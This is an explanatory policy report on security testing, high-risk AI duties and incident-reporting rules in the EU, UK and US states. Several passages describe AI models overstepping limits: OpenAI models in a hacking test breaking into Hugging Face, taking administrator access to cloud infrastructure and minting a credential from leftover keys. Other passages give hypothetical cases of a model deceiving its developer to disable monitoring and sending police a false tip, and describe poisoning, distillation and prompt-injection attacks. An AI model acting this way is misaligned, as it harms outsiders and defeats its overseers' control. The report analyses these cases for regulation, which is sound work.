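ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, has 13 principles covering a system's life from design to disposal. Developers must test every model and system they release, as part of a security assessment, and deployers must test before use. An AI system may have only the permissions it needs on other systems. Developers must also limit attacks through their interfaces, for instance by restricting how quickly customers can query a model.

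Part of the ETSI standard deals with tampering before release. An attacker can poison a model by planting harmful examples on websites that developers collect for training, and the developer may not find out until much later. ETSI therefore requires developers to document where they got public training data, and recommends recording the web address and date. If someone later reports a poisoned site, the developer can check whether it used that site. Developers must also publish cryptographic hashes, which work like fingerprints for files, so that customers can check that nobody has altered the model they received.

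The standard has two main weaknesses as evidence. It recommends independent security testers but does not require them, and it sets no pass mark for tests such as the one on the email assistant. Two companies could both meet the standard even if attacks succeed much more often against one than the other.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. It specifically mentions poisoned data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes and attacks on confidentiality. The level of cybersecurity must be "appropriate", so a company has to argue from its own test results that it has done enough. The ETSI standard cites the AI Act only as background, so meeting the standard does not by itself prove compliance with Article 15.

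Someone can also copy a model by using the product. In distillation, someone collects a model's answers in bulk and trains another model on them. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI warned that AI companies based in China were doing this to American frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). A register of weight copies would not reveal such an attack, because the weights never leave the developer's servers. RAND's SL3 benchmark limits how many queries one set of credentials can make, but an attacker can open many accounts. A better test would be whether the developer notices hundreds of accounts working together.

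### What ordinary security certificates miss

Many companies already hold information security certificates. The best known is for ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing security risks. Service companies also commission SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant examines their controls. Both are useful evidence about ordinary weaknesses that attackers use against AI companies too, such as accounts that stay open after employees leave.

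A certificate may cover only part of a company, so a customer has to check whether it covers the training systems or just the sales platform. The assessor may also have had no reason to test for poisoned training data, prompt injection or distillation. For example, an email assistant could follow a hidden instruction even if every password, software update and access log was in order.

General frameworks also tend to let each organisation decide how much security it needs. RAND considers this reasonable when a company mainly risks its own money, but a problem when a breach could harm society. Two developers could hold the same certificate even if one had planned for petty criminals and the other for a foreign intelligence agency. RAND's benchmarks include ordinary standards among other requirements. At SL4, for example, a developer must meet FedRAMP High, the top tier of a US government security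 programme for cloud services, and have people try to steal its model weights.

### Why security evidence is harder to publish

Publishing the share of harmful requests that a model refuses usually doesn't help anyone attack it. A penetration-test report is riskier to publish because it may describe ways to break into the developer's systems. Even a register of weight copies would show a thief where to find them. The state laws let developers redact published documents to protect their cybersecurity, but a dishonest developer could give the same reason for hiding poor security.

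A developer could safely publish which attackers its Security Goal covers, who tested its defences, how long the testers had and what was outside their scope. It could also report how many serious flaws the testers found and how many it had fixed, without describing the flaws. This would give customers more evidence than a statement that the company takes security seriously.

Regulators and auditors need the rest of the evidence. EU signatories must give the AI Office any available reports from outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality allows. In Illinois, developers may require auditors to read sensitive material on the premises and forbid them to copy it. These limits are reasonable because an auditor's laptop holding several developers' security plans would be a valuable target for attackers. But they should not stop the auditor from checking the systems directly. *Frontier AI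 Auditing* (2026) argues that outsiders should verify developers' security claims using secure access to non-public information, which would also let them examine more than the public product.

Hardware may eventually let inspectors check some claims without exposing a company's defences. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes devices that physically control access to a model's weights and could support verifiable commitments about where the model runs and who can use it. An inspector could check the device's records instead of relying on the company's description of its network. The records would not show whether someone had copied the weights before the company installed the device.

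## Evidence for high-risk uses: developers and deployers

The frontier laws put duties on whoever trains a very capable model, whatever people later use it for, while other laws attach duties to the use. Under the EU AI Act, a simple statistical model that ranks job applicants is "high-risk", but a frontier model that suggests holiday destinations is not. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists high-risk uses including critical infrastructure, exam scoring, recruitment, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery.

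Suppose a hospital wants software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. The hospital needs to know how often the software would leave someone with a heart attack in the waiting room. A test of whether the underlying model could help build a weapon is of little use for this. The error rate depends partly on the hospital's own patients and staff, so the Act splits the duties between the developer and the deployer. In this example, the developer is a software company that built its triage system on another company's general-purpose model.

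### When a triage system is high-risk

A system can be high-risk under the Act if Annex III lists its use, such as deciding who gets a loan. It can also be high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, and EU product law requires an outside assessment of that product.

The draft examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services* put a system that prioritises emergency patients under Annex III even if it performs no clinical assessment. A tool that also gives clinical guidance about individual patients is probably a medical device, in which case both sets of duties apply, as Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) explains. Ranking emergency patients well is hard without assessing them clinically, so most serious triage products will probably have both sets of duties.

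A system remains high-risk even if a nurse checks every ranking. But the Act exempts some listed systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks. In the Commission's examples, a chatbot that gives a case handler personalised legal advice on a benefits claim is high-risk, while software that summarises medical reports for the same case handler is exempt if the case handler must review the reports. This safeguard works only if someone reads the original reports, because a summary that omits the decisive symptom can otherwise settle the case. The developer decides whether the exemption applies, but must document its reasons, which national authorities can request.

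### What the developer has to show

Article 9 of the Act requires the developer to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For the triage system, the obvious danger is that it could rank a seriously ill patient too low. It might also make this mistake more often for some groups than for others, and nurses might trust a wrong ranking. The developer must keep this work up to date after the sale.

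The training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative. The developer also has to choose what the model learns to predict. If the developer labels past patients as urgent only when staff admitted them quickly, the model may learn to repeat the staff's mistakes. The American healthcare model that used past costs to measure illness had this kind of flaw.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the instructions for use must state that level and how the developer measured it. Overall accuracy can be misleading. If 10% of arrivals are urgent, a system that labels every patient non-urgent is right 90% of the time but misses every urgent patient. A hospital should look for the share of urgent patients that the system identified and the share of other patients that it wrongly moved up the queue, with separate figures for groups such as children and the very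 old.

The same article covers robustness and cybersecurity. The developer could show robustness by testing the system with missing blood pressure readings or misspelled symptoms. Systems that keep learning after sale also need protection against feedback loops. If the triage system ranks one group too low, those patients get fewer early tests. Their records then contain fewer signs of serious illness, and the next version may rank the group even lower.

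All of this goes into the technical documentation, which the developer must complete before sale and keep for ten years. It includes the system's intended purpose, design choices, data, known limits, monitoring plans, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. The documentation is close to a safety case in content, but the Act does not require the developer to set out an argument linking each claim to its evidence.

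### Who assesses the system

For most uses in Annex III, the developer carries out the conformity assessment itself. It checks its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that it developed the system as documented. It then signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database.

Other systems may need a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to carry out conformity assessments. The current rules include changes made by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus.

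| System | Who carries out the assessment | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| **Annex III uses other than biometrics**, such as hiring, credit, infrastructure and emergency triage | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
| **Biometric systems in Annex III**, such as remote face recognition | The developer, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise an outside body | 2 December 2027 |
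| **AI in products under EU product law**, such as medical devices | Whoever product law requires | 2 August 2028 |
| **Systems in both categories** | Whoever product law requires | Probably 2 December 2027, since the Annex III duties start first |

If the triage system only sorts the queue, its developer can assess it alone. If it is also a medical device, an outside body will almost certainly have to examine it, because device law exempts only the lowest-risk class. A hospital can tell whether an outside body was involved by checking the CE mark for that body's identification number.

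One of the Act's recitals justifies self-assessment partly on the grounds that product certifiers have limited experience with the risks of AI outside products. That concern was reasonable, and requiring outside assessment of every recruitment tool at once could have created a long queue. But the resulting division of effort is odd, because a company that sells software for deciding who gets unemployment benefit can approve its own work, even though a mistake could leave thousands of people without an income.

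### The missing standards

Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A system that meets one the EU has formally published is presumed to meet the matching requirement of the Act. In May 2023 the Commission requested standards for high-risk AI, due by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service has kept updated.

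A quality management standard helps a developer organise its work, but it cannot determine what share of urgent patients a triage system must identify. For now, the developer has to choose a figure and defend it. Two companies could choose different figures, and a hospital comparing their products would have no official benchmark.

The delay also affects who does the assessment. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. When the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for such systems. Without them, it will need an outside body, as will developers of biometric systems.

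### Later dates, and an exemption for older systems

Duties for the uses in Annex III were due to start in August 2026. The omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them by 16 months and those for AI in regulated products by a year. The reasons given in its recitals are the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a type of system, so if the triage developer lawfully sells one copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to private hospitals afterwards without a conformity assessment under the AI Act. Developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

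The exemption saves companies from reconstructing years of records for old products. It also gives them a reason to launch early and avoid improvements that might count as significant changes. A hospital buying a product in 2028 should therefore ask when the developer first sold that version, because two similar products may come with very different amounts of evidence.

### What the hospital has to do

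The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties, which the omnibus did not change. The hospital must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary training, competence and authority. If it controls the input data, it must ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the system's performance. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the developer and the authorities and stop using the system. After a serious incident, it must tell the developer first and then the authorities. It must also tell patients that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them.

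IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that companies often point to an organisational chart as evidence of oversight. Better evidence would name the reviewer, state what decisions that person can take and what should make them intervene, and record what happened when the system behaved abnormally. In the hospital, this might be a record that the senior nurse switched the ranking off at 2 a.m. after three obvious errors, and that the hospital called the developer the next morning.

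The hospital must keep the triage system's automatic logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months may be far too short in medicine, where a patient may not learn for years that a delay caused lasting damage. The duty covers only logs under the hospital's control, so if the system runs on the developer's servers, the hospital should secure access to the logs in its contract.

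The Act does not list exactly what a triage log must contain. To support an investigation, the log would need to record the information entered, the ranking, the model version and the nurse's final decision. Without the version, investigators could not tell whether a run of mistakes began with an update.

### The fundamental-rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the Act requires some deployers to assess the effect on people's rights before they first use a system listed in Annex III, unless the system is for managing critical infrastructure. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A triage system would therefore need this assessment in a public hospital but not in a private clinic that provides no public services.

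The hospital must describe how it will use the system and how often, who is likely to be affected, how they might be harmed, and how staff will oversee the system. It must also explain what it will do if something goes wrong, including how patients can complain. The hospital might find, for example, that patients who speak little of the local language describe their symptoms less fully and so get lower rankings. It could then require a nurse to assess those patients in person.

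The hospital must notify the national authority of the results. The omnibus allows it to reuse relevant parts of its data protection assessment and requires the AI Office to produce a questionnaire for deployers. This will save work, but the hospital can't just copy the privacy assessment, because it can protect patients' records and still make one group wait longer than others.

No assessment result automatically stops the hospital from using the system. The assessment is also only a forecast, so it is of little use unless the hospital compares it with what happens to patients.

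### How evidence gets lost between companies

The triage developer depends on the company that supplied its general-purpose model. The Act requires that supplier to provide documentation that gives system developers a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. But the minimum contents, such as the model's design, inputs and training data, do not include its accuracy at medical triage, which the supplier may never have tested.

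The two companies must also agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will provide. The European Union's omnibus made breaches of this duty subject to fines. The duty also covers suppliers of free, open-source general-purpose models, but a developer who downloads one from a website may have nobody to negotiate with.

The hospital, in turn, receives only part of the developer's evidence. The full technical documentation is for regulators and notified bodies, and the Act entitles the hospital only to the instructions for use. These must cover accuracy and known risks, but a hospital that wants the test reports behind the figures has to ask for them in its contract, and it has the most bargaining power before it signs.

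An unannounced update can make good evidence out of date. Suppose the hospital's emergency department sees ten urgent patients a day and the system identifies 92% of them. The supplier quietly changes the model, and the share falls to 88%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change with a conventional statistical test, the hospital would have to follow about 320 urgent patients, roughly a month's worth. By then, the system would have missed about 13 more patients than it would have with the old model. The hospital would also need to establish which patients were really urgent, which it cannot do from the system's own logs.

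A contract can largely prevent this by fixing the model version and requiring notice of any change. The developer can then rerun a saved set of past cases before it installs the new version. If the set had 1,000 urgent cases, the developer would see about 120 misses instead of 80, and could reject the update before it reached a patient. If a change goes beyond what the original conformity assessment allowed for and affects compliance, the system needs a new assessment.

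Evidence can also be missing because nobody tested the use. Suppose the hospital never buys a triage system, and a doctor connects a general office chatbot to the patient list to do triage. By giving the chatbot a high-risk purpose, the hospital may legally become its developer and take on all of a developer's duties. The chatbot's original developer would normally have to hand over documentation, explain known failures and allow access for testing. These duties are subject to the protection of trade secrets, as the text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows. They do not apply if the original developer has clearly specified that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system.

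This exception is fair to a company that never intended its chatbot for hospitals, but it leaves the hospital with a developer's duties and almost none of the evidence a developer would have. The sensible course is for the hospital to stop using the chatbot for triage.

### What only the deployer can find out

The developer's accuracy figure may be correct for its own tests but not for the hospital. Suppose the system identifies 96% of urgent patients under 80 but only 85% of those aged 80 or over. In the developer's tests, 10% of urgent patients were in the older group, so the system identified about 95% overall. At a hospital where 40% of urgent patients are that old, the same software would identify about 92%, and the share it misses would rise from 5.1% to 8.4%. The developer could have published the figures for each age group, but only the hospital knows the ages of its own patients.

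The hospital also controls how staff use the system. If nurses accept 99% of its rankings, the system may be very good, or the nurses may have stopped checking. To find out, the hospital could give nurses 50 invented cases with wrong rankings in a training exercise and count how many they correct. A developer can run a similar study with volunteers, but volunteers in a quiet room behave differently from tired staff working on a weekend night.

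The most important evidence is what happened to patients. The system's log may show that it ranked a patient as low priority, but only the hospital's medical records are likely to show that the patient collapsed an hour later. The hospital should also track patients who went home, since some of the worst mistakes will appear only when a patient returns or goes to another hospital. If the hospital reports only dramatic failures to the developer, the developer may never learn about smaller delays, which are more common.

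A busy hospital may not have time to gather this evidence, and a small hospital sees too few serious cases to detect a modest fall in accuracy. The developer or a regulator could combine results from hospitals using the same version of the system, but those hospitals would need to record outcomes in the same way.

### Colorado's retreat

Colorado's 2024 act would have regulated high-risk uses in a similar way. It would have required annual impact assessments, and reasonable care from developers and deployers. The state repealed the act before it took effect. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored its replacement, called the old law "pretty aggressive" (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

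Colorado's governor signed the new law, SB 26-189, in May 2026. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted in May that a legal challenge by the AI developer xAI could delay it.

ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops the duty of care and the annual assessments but keeps duties to disclose information and keep records. The state's attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation. People can correct inaccurate personal data and, in some cases, ask a human to reconsider a decision. But according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, many organisations likely to use the AI tools it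 covers are exempt, and individuals cannot sue under the law.

Losing the impact assessments matters because discrimination often shows up only across many decisions. A woman rejected by a hiring tool may be able to get her case reviewed, but she cannot see whether the tool rejects women more often than equally qualified men. The company could calculate this, but the new law no longer requires the annual assessment that might have included the calculation. The attorney general may be able to work it out from the company's records, but only after deciding to investigate.

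### Assurance under existing law in the UK

UK regulators apply existing laws to AI and treat assurance as one way for a company to show that it complies. Four of them cooperate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, whose *AI Assurance* (2025) describes how each sees it:

- **The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO)**, which enforces data protection law, looks for outside audits or accreditation when it audits an organisation. During investigations, it has asked developers or their customers to commission an independent audit.
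- **Ofcom**, the communications regulator, recommends that online services consider outside assessments when they assess the risk of illegal content.
- **The Financial Conduct Authority** lets firms use assurance to support compliance, but holds the firm responsible for treating customers fairly whatever technology it uses.
- **The Competition and Markets Authority** can demand a company's data and code. It can also fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, whether the company built the AI system or bought it.

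In the UK, a hospital's triage system would come under the ICO when it handles patients' data, and under the medical device regulator if it is a medical device.

This approach has the advantage of already being in force, while most of the EU's high-risk duties have yet to begin. Regulators can also ask for evidence that suits the case instead of a standard file. The method does find problems. For example, the ICO's voluntary audits of organisations that make or provide AI recruitment tools found considerable room for improvement in data protection and the management of AI risks.

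A company that has not commissioned an assessment may have little evidence to show a regulator. By the time the regulator asks, it may be impossible to reconstruct what the system did a year earlier, especially if the supplier has replaced the model and nobody kept the logs.

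## What must be disclosed, to whom and when

The frontier laws specify in advance which documents a developer must produce, when they are due and who receives them, so developers must provide evidence without waiting for a regulator to ask. Customers and researchers want to compare developers, a regulator needs enough detail to challenge a developer's claims, and an auditor has to see the records behind those claims.

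| | Public | Regulator | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California** | Safety framework and transparency report, with redactions | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | No audit duty |
| **New York, from 2027** | Same as California | Same as California, plus a statement of the company's identity and main owners | No audit duty |
| **Illinois, from 2027** | Same as California, plus a redacted audit report; frameworks and audits start in 2028 | Same as New York, plus the redacted audit report | Everything reasonably necessary, without redactions |
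| **EU Code of Practice** | Summaries of the framework and Model Report, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Full framework, full Model Report and incident reports | No yearly compliance audit, though outside evaluators test many models |

California's officials check a released model mostly by reading the same redacted documents as the public. In the EU, the AI Office sees nearly everything, while the public may see only a summary.

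### Safety frameworks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten subjects that a large developer's safety framework must address. They include how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model crosses one, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages risks from using its models internally.

Each company chooses its own thresholds. In the hacking case described earlier, the developer set its limit at 15 exercises out of 40. A rival could set it at 30 and still comply. The duty is useful mainly because the company must follow what it publishes, so outsiders can compare its conduct with its promises.

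A company may change those promises. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. On a plain reading, a company could raise its hacking threshold on 1 June, release a model under the new threshold on 2 June and publish the change on 1 July. Requiring publication before a change takes effect would close this gap.

New York's wording is a little stricter because it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the ten subjects. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents this as an improvement on California's law. The office that will run the scheme can also make rules, such as requiring developers to send it their frameworks directly.

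California's act gives no agency a similar power over what frameworks contain. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53 (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), nonetheless counts the frameworks' level of detail among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. The attorney general could influence how detailed they are by deciding which vague frameworks to challenge.

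### Transparency reports

A transparency report covers a single model and is due by the time the developer makes a new or substantially modified model available to others. Giving a model to outside testers does not count as making it available. The developer can put the information in a system card, a document many companies already publish with a new model.

Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, but the laws do not specify how detailed a summary must be. The developer in the hacking case could report that novices solved 11 exercises with the model and 8 without it, that an agent solved 13, and that the limit was 15. Or it could write only that the model "remained below our threshold for cyber risk". Both are summaries, but only the first shows how close the model came to the limit.

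Illinois also requires large developers to provide the summaries in a machine-readable format, which would let researchers collect results from several companies automatically. This will not help much unless the companies report comparable numbers instead of only saying that results are "below our threshold".

Each developer's framework also explains how it decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new report. A developer that makes many small updates might therefore never meet its own standard for a substantial modification, even if the updates together make the model much more capable.

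None of this applies while a company keeps a model in-house. Instead, a large developer must send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets the developer set another reasonable schedule, but the New York State Senate's text requires the state office to agree to it.

### The EU Model Report

The Model Report gives the AI Office much more than the states' regulators receive. Besides the justification required by Measure 7.2, the European Commission's Code of Practice requires the report to describe how the company developed the model, how people use it or are expected to use it, and the principles the model is meant to follow. The company must include the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions the model receives before a conversation begins. It must also estimate each systemic risk and compare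 its level when safeguards are in place with its level when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities.

The AI Office gets all relevant test results and the five or more samples from each evaluation described earlier. The samples must be random so that the company cannot choose the most flattering ones. But if only one of 1,000 runs was alarming, a random sample of five would have just a 0.5% chance of including it. The Code therefore requires the company to add any run that materially informs its understanding of a risk.

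The company must also outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months and how later models may differ. It must report developments that could affect risk more widely, such as a model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to follow. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail where their limited capacity requires it.

The AI Office must have access to the Model Report by the day of release, so it may have no chance to read the report before people start using the model. The company can delay the full report by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. The company must then immediately send an interim report with its justification and any wider changes in risk, but it need not include the test results.

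If a company released a model on Monday, 1 March 2027, and used the whole delay, the full report would arrive on 22 March. For those three weeks, the AI Office could read why the company thought the risks were acceptable but might not be able to check those reasons against the evidence. If the company had published the weights, it could no longer withdraw the model by the time the report arrived.

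If the company later deliberately changes the model in a way that undermines its justification, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must send a new version at least every six months. It can skip this six-month update if the model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed, if a more capable model will come out within a month, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

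### Redactions and public-records requests

All three states let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. For example, a developer could usefully explain that it removed 40 questions about recovering viruses but left the scores. If it gives only "trade secrets" as the reason, readers can't tell whether it removed a training method or an embarrassing result.

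Developers must keep the unredacted information for five years. This preserves evidence, but neither California's act nor New York's amended text gives the regulator a routine right to read it. New York's original version would have let the attorney general see the unredacted safety protocol, according to MultiState. In Illinois, auditors will see the full documents from 2028. The EU's AI Office gets the Model Report unredacted unless national security law requires redactions.

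Some documents are not made public even in redacted form. The three states exempt incident reports and summaries of internal risks from freedom-of-information requests. Illinois also exempts any auditors' notes and working papers that the state obtains. California's legislature justified its exemptions by finding that disclosing such information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

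This is a good reason to withhold details of a flaw that attackers could still use, but a weaker reason to keep them secret years after the developer has fixed it. The exemptions have no expiry date. A journalist cannot use a records request to find out whether a developer reported an incident, let alone whether it did so on time.

Instead, the states will produce yearly reports with anonymised and combined information about incidents, beginning in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Johnson (2025), a reporter at CalMatters, points out that the public will not learn from California's report which AI models pose a threat. With so few large developers, the states will struggle to give details without identifying the company. If California received only one report in a year, it might publish little more than that count.

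### What counts as an incident

The three states use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". It covers four situations:

- **Weights:** someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophe:** harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
- **Loss of control:** a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
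- **Deception:** a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Only the deception clause in California's definition can apply before anyone has suffered harm. New York's original definition was broader and, according to the National Law Review, included theft of weights, critical failures of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorised use of a frontier model. The March 2026 amendment replaced it with California's.

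The EU Code covers more kinds of harm than the state laws do. If a chatbot's medical advice led to one person's death, a company that signed the Code would have to report it. The state laws would not require a report unless the death came from stolen model weights or a loss of control, because a single death is far below their threshold for a catastrophe.

| | What starts the clock | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it |
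|---|---|---|---|
| **California** | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| **New York** | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| **Illinois** | The developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general |
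| **EU Code** | The company becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm or a breach of fundamental-rights law | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

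The event that starts a reporting period can matter more than the period's length. Suppose an engineer finds signs in the logs on a Monday that a model has deceived its developer and disabled its monitoring, and the company confirms this three weeks later. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only on confirmation, which would give it five weeks from that Monday to report. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period might have started that Monday.

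The states mainly require the first report to give the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies. Under the EU Code, the first report must also cover the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response, as far as the company knows them. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident. Within 60 days of resolving it, the company must send a final report that analyses the root cause, including any safeguards that failed.

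*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the state laws as an emerging patchwork. The states partly address this by letting developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule once the state has designated one. Illinois will accept a federal rule only if it also requires independent audits.

### Testing the definitions: OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of whether they could find and exploit software flaws by themselves. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards. The attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited weaknesses in Hugging Face's data-processing software, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the first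 recovered action to 9 July and the entry into production systems to 11 July. Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July.

Hugging Face told the public about the attack on 16 July, before it knew which model was responsible. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI identified its own models as the ones responsible on 21 July.

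California's law was already in force, but its definition probably did not cover the attack. The definition of catastrophic risk lists autonomous cyberattacks, but nobody is known to have died or been injured, and there is no sign of damage anywhere near $1 billion. The clause on deception is the only other one that could apply.

That clause arguably applies because the models got around OpenAI's controls. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. In a separate test, another model found key material left behind by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential. But exploiting a software flaw is not obviously deceiving the developer. OpenAI could also argue that the models were in a test designed to elicit hacking. The best reply is that the test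 was designed to elicit hacking only inside a sandbox, not attacks on OpenAI or Hugging Face.

The EU Code, which OpenAI has signed, fits the event much better because a cyberattack can be a serious cybersecurity breach even if it injures nobody. OpenAI's initial report was due by 26 July if it first learned of its models' involvement on 21 July, or by 21 July if it realised when Hugging Face went public on 16 July. The deadline depended on when OpenAI connected its own logs to an attack that the victim had already noticed, so a developer with poor monitoring would get more time.

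A required report could also have answered questions that OpenAI's public statements left open, such as which models were involved. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI blamed a combination of models "including" two that it described, so there may have been others. The Code requires a company to identify the model involved, to the best of its knowledge.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before Congress, might not require anyone to report a repeat of the attack on Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, two representatives cited the attack as an example of the danger when they introduced the bill on 23 July, though it was drafted before the attack became public. The bill requires reports only for a short list of events that occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began in a structured test. Some exclusion for testing makes sense, since evaluators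 try to provoke bad behaviour and might otherwise have to report every success. But the exclusion should end when a model affects someone outside the test.

### Testing the definitions: a false tip to the police

A model can also affect outsiders without doing much damage. Suppose a developer tests one of its smaller models with live internet access, and the model sends the police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police ignore the tip, and the developer finds out only weeks later.

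The states' definition does not appear to cover the false tip, because the tip injures nobody and the model misleads the police, not its developer. A smaller model may also have used too little computing power to count as a frontier model. California and Illinois encourage but do not require reports about models below the threshold.

The tip would probably not count as a serious incident under the EU Code either, because it does no serious harm. It might be a "near miss", which the Code defines as a situation that could have become a serious incident but did not. If detectives believed the tip and arrested an innocent person, the company might have to report a breach of fundamental rights within 15 days of learning that its model was involved.

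Companies that signed the Code must consider near misses when they identify risks. They must also update the Model Report if a near miss materially undermines their argument that the risks are acceptable. They do not have to report each near miss individually. A company could therefore decide that 20 near misses were all minor, and the AI Office might not see that they shared a cause until a serious incident occurred.

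A better rule would add a second category for incidents in which a model takes an unauthorised action that affects outsiders, whether or not anyone is hurt. Developers could report these incidents confidentially in batches, perhaps every month, so that regulators don't get many urgent notices about trivial mistakes. The attack on Hugging Face and the false tip would both qualify. The drawbacks would be more paperwork and some disputes about which actions count as unauthorised.

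### Whistleblowers as a check on self-reporting

All these duties depend on the company to recognise an incident and admit it. An employee may know that it has done neither.

California protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. They need reasonable cause for their belief but do not have to prove it.

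Large developers must also provide an internal channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. The company must give the reporting employee monthly updates on its investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. If an employee accuses a director, the company need not share that report with the director.

The rules of proof help an employee who sues over retaliation. Suppose a safety tester reports a hidden test result and loses her job a month later. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

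The act's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job includes managing AI risk. An engineer who maintains cloud servers might be the first to notice an administrator account that a model created, but if managing AI risk is not part of his job, he would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which the act leaves in place. The act also does not protect employees who go to a journalist.

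Illinois has similar rules but omits California's provisions on proof and legal fees. Its act also seems to contain a drafting error. It exempts employee reports made under Section 30 from public-records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. A court might correct the mistake, but until then employees cannot be sure that their reports will stay confidential.

New York's original law prohibited retaliation against employees who disclosed certain risks to the developer or the attorney general. The amended text has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York depend on general employment law. Under the EU Code, a policy against retaliation is one sign of a healthy risk culture. The EU's separate whistleblower directive also applies.

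### How much should companies publish?

The main benefit of publication is that more people can find mistakes. A regulator may have only a few specialists, while outside researchers, competitors and customers can all examine a public report. Reed and colleagues discovered from published reports alone that OpenAI's choice of test format had hidden an improvement in a model's virology skills. A regulator could also have found this, but only if its staff had checked.

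Trade secrets justify less redaction than companies might want. A rival could benefit from a detailed description of a training method, but it would learn little of commercial value from the size of a test, the score that would have triggered safeguards, or the number of days outside evaluators had for testing. Readers also need these details most when judging a safety claim.

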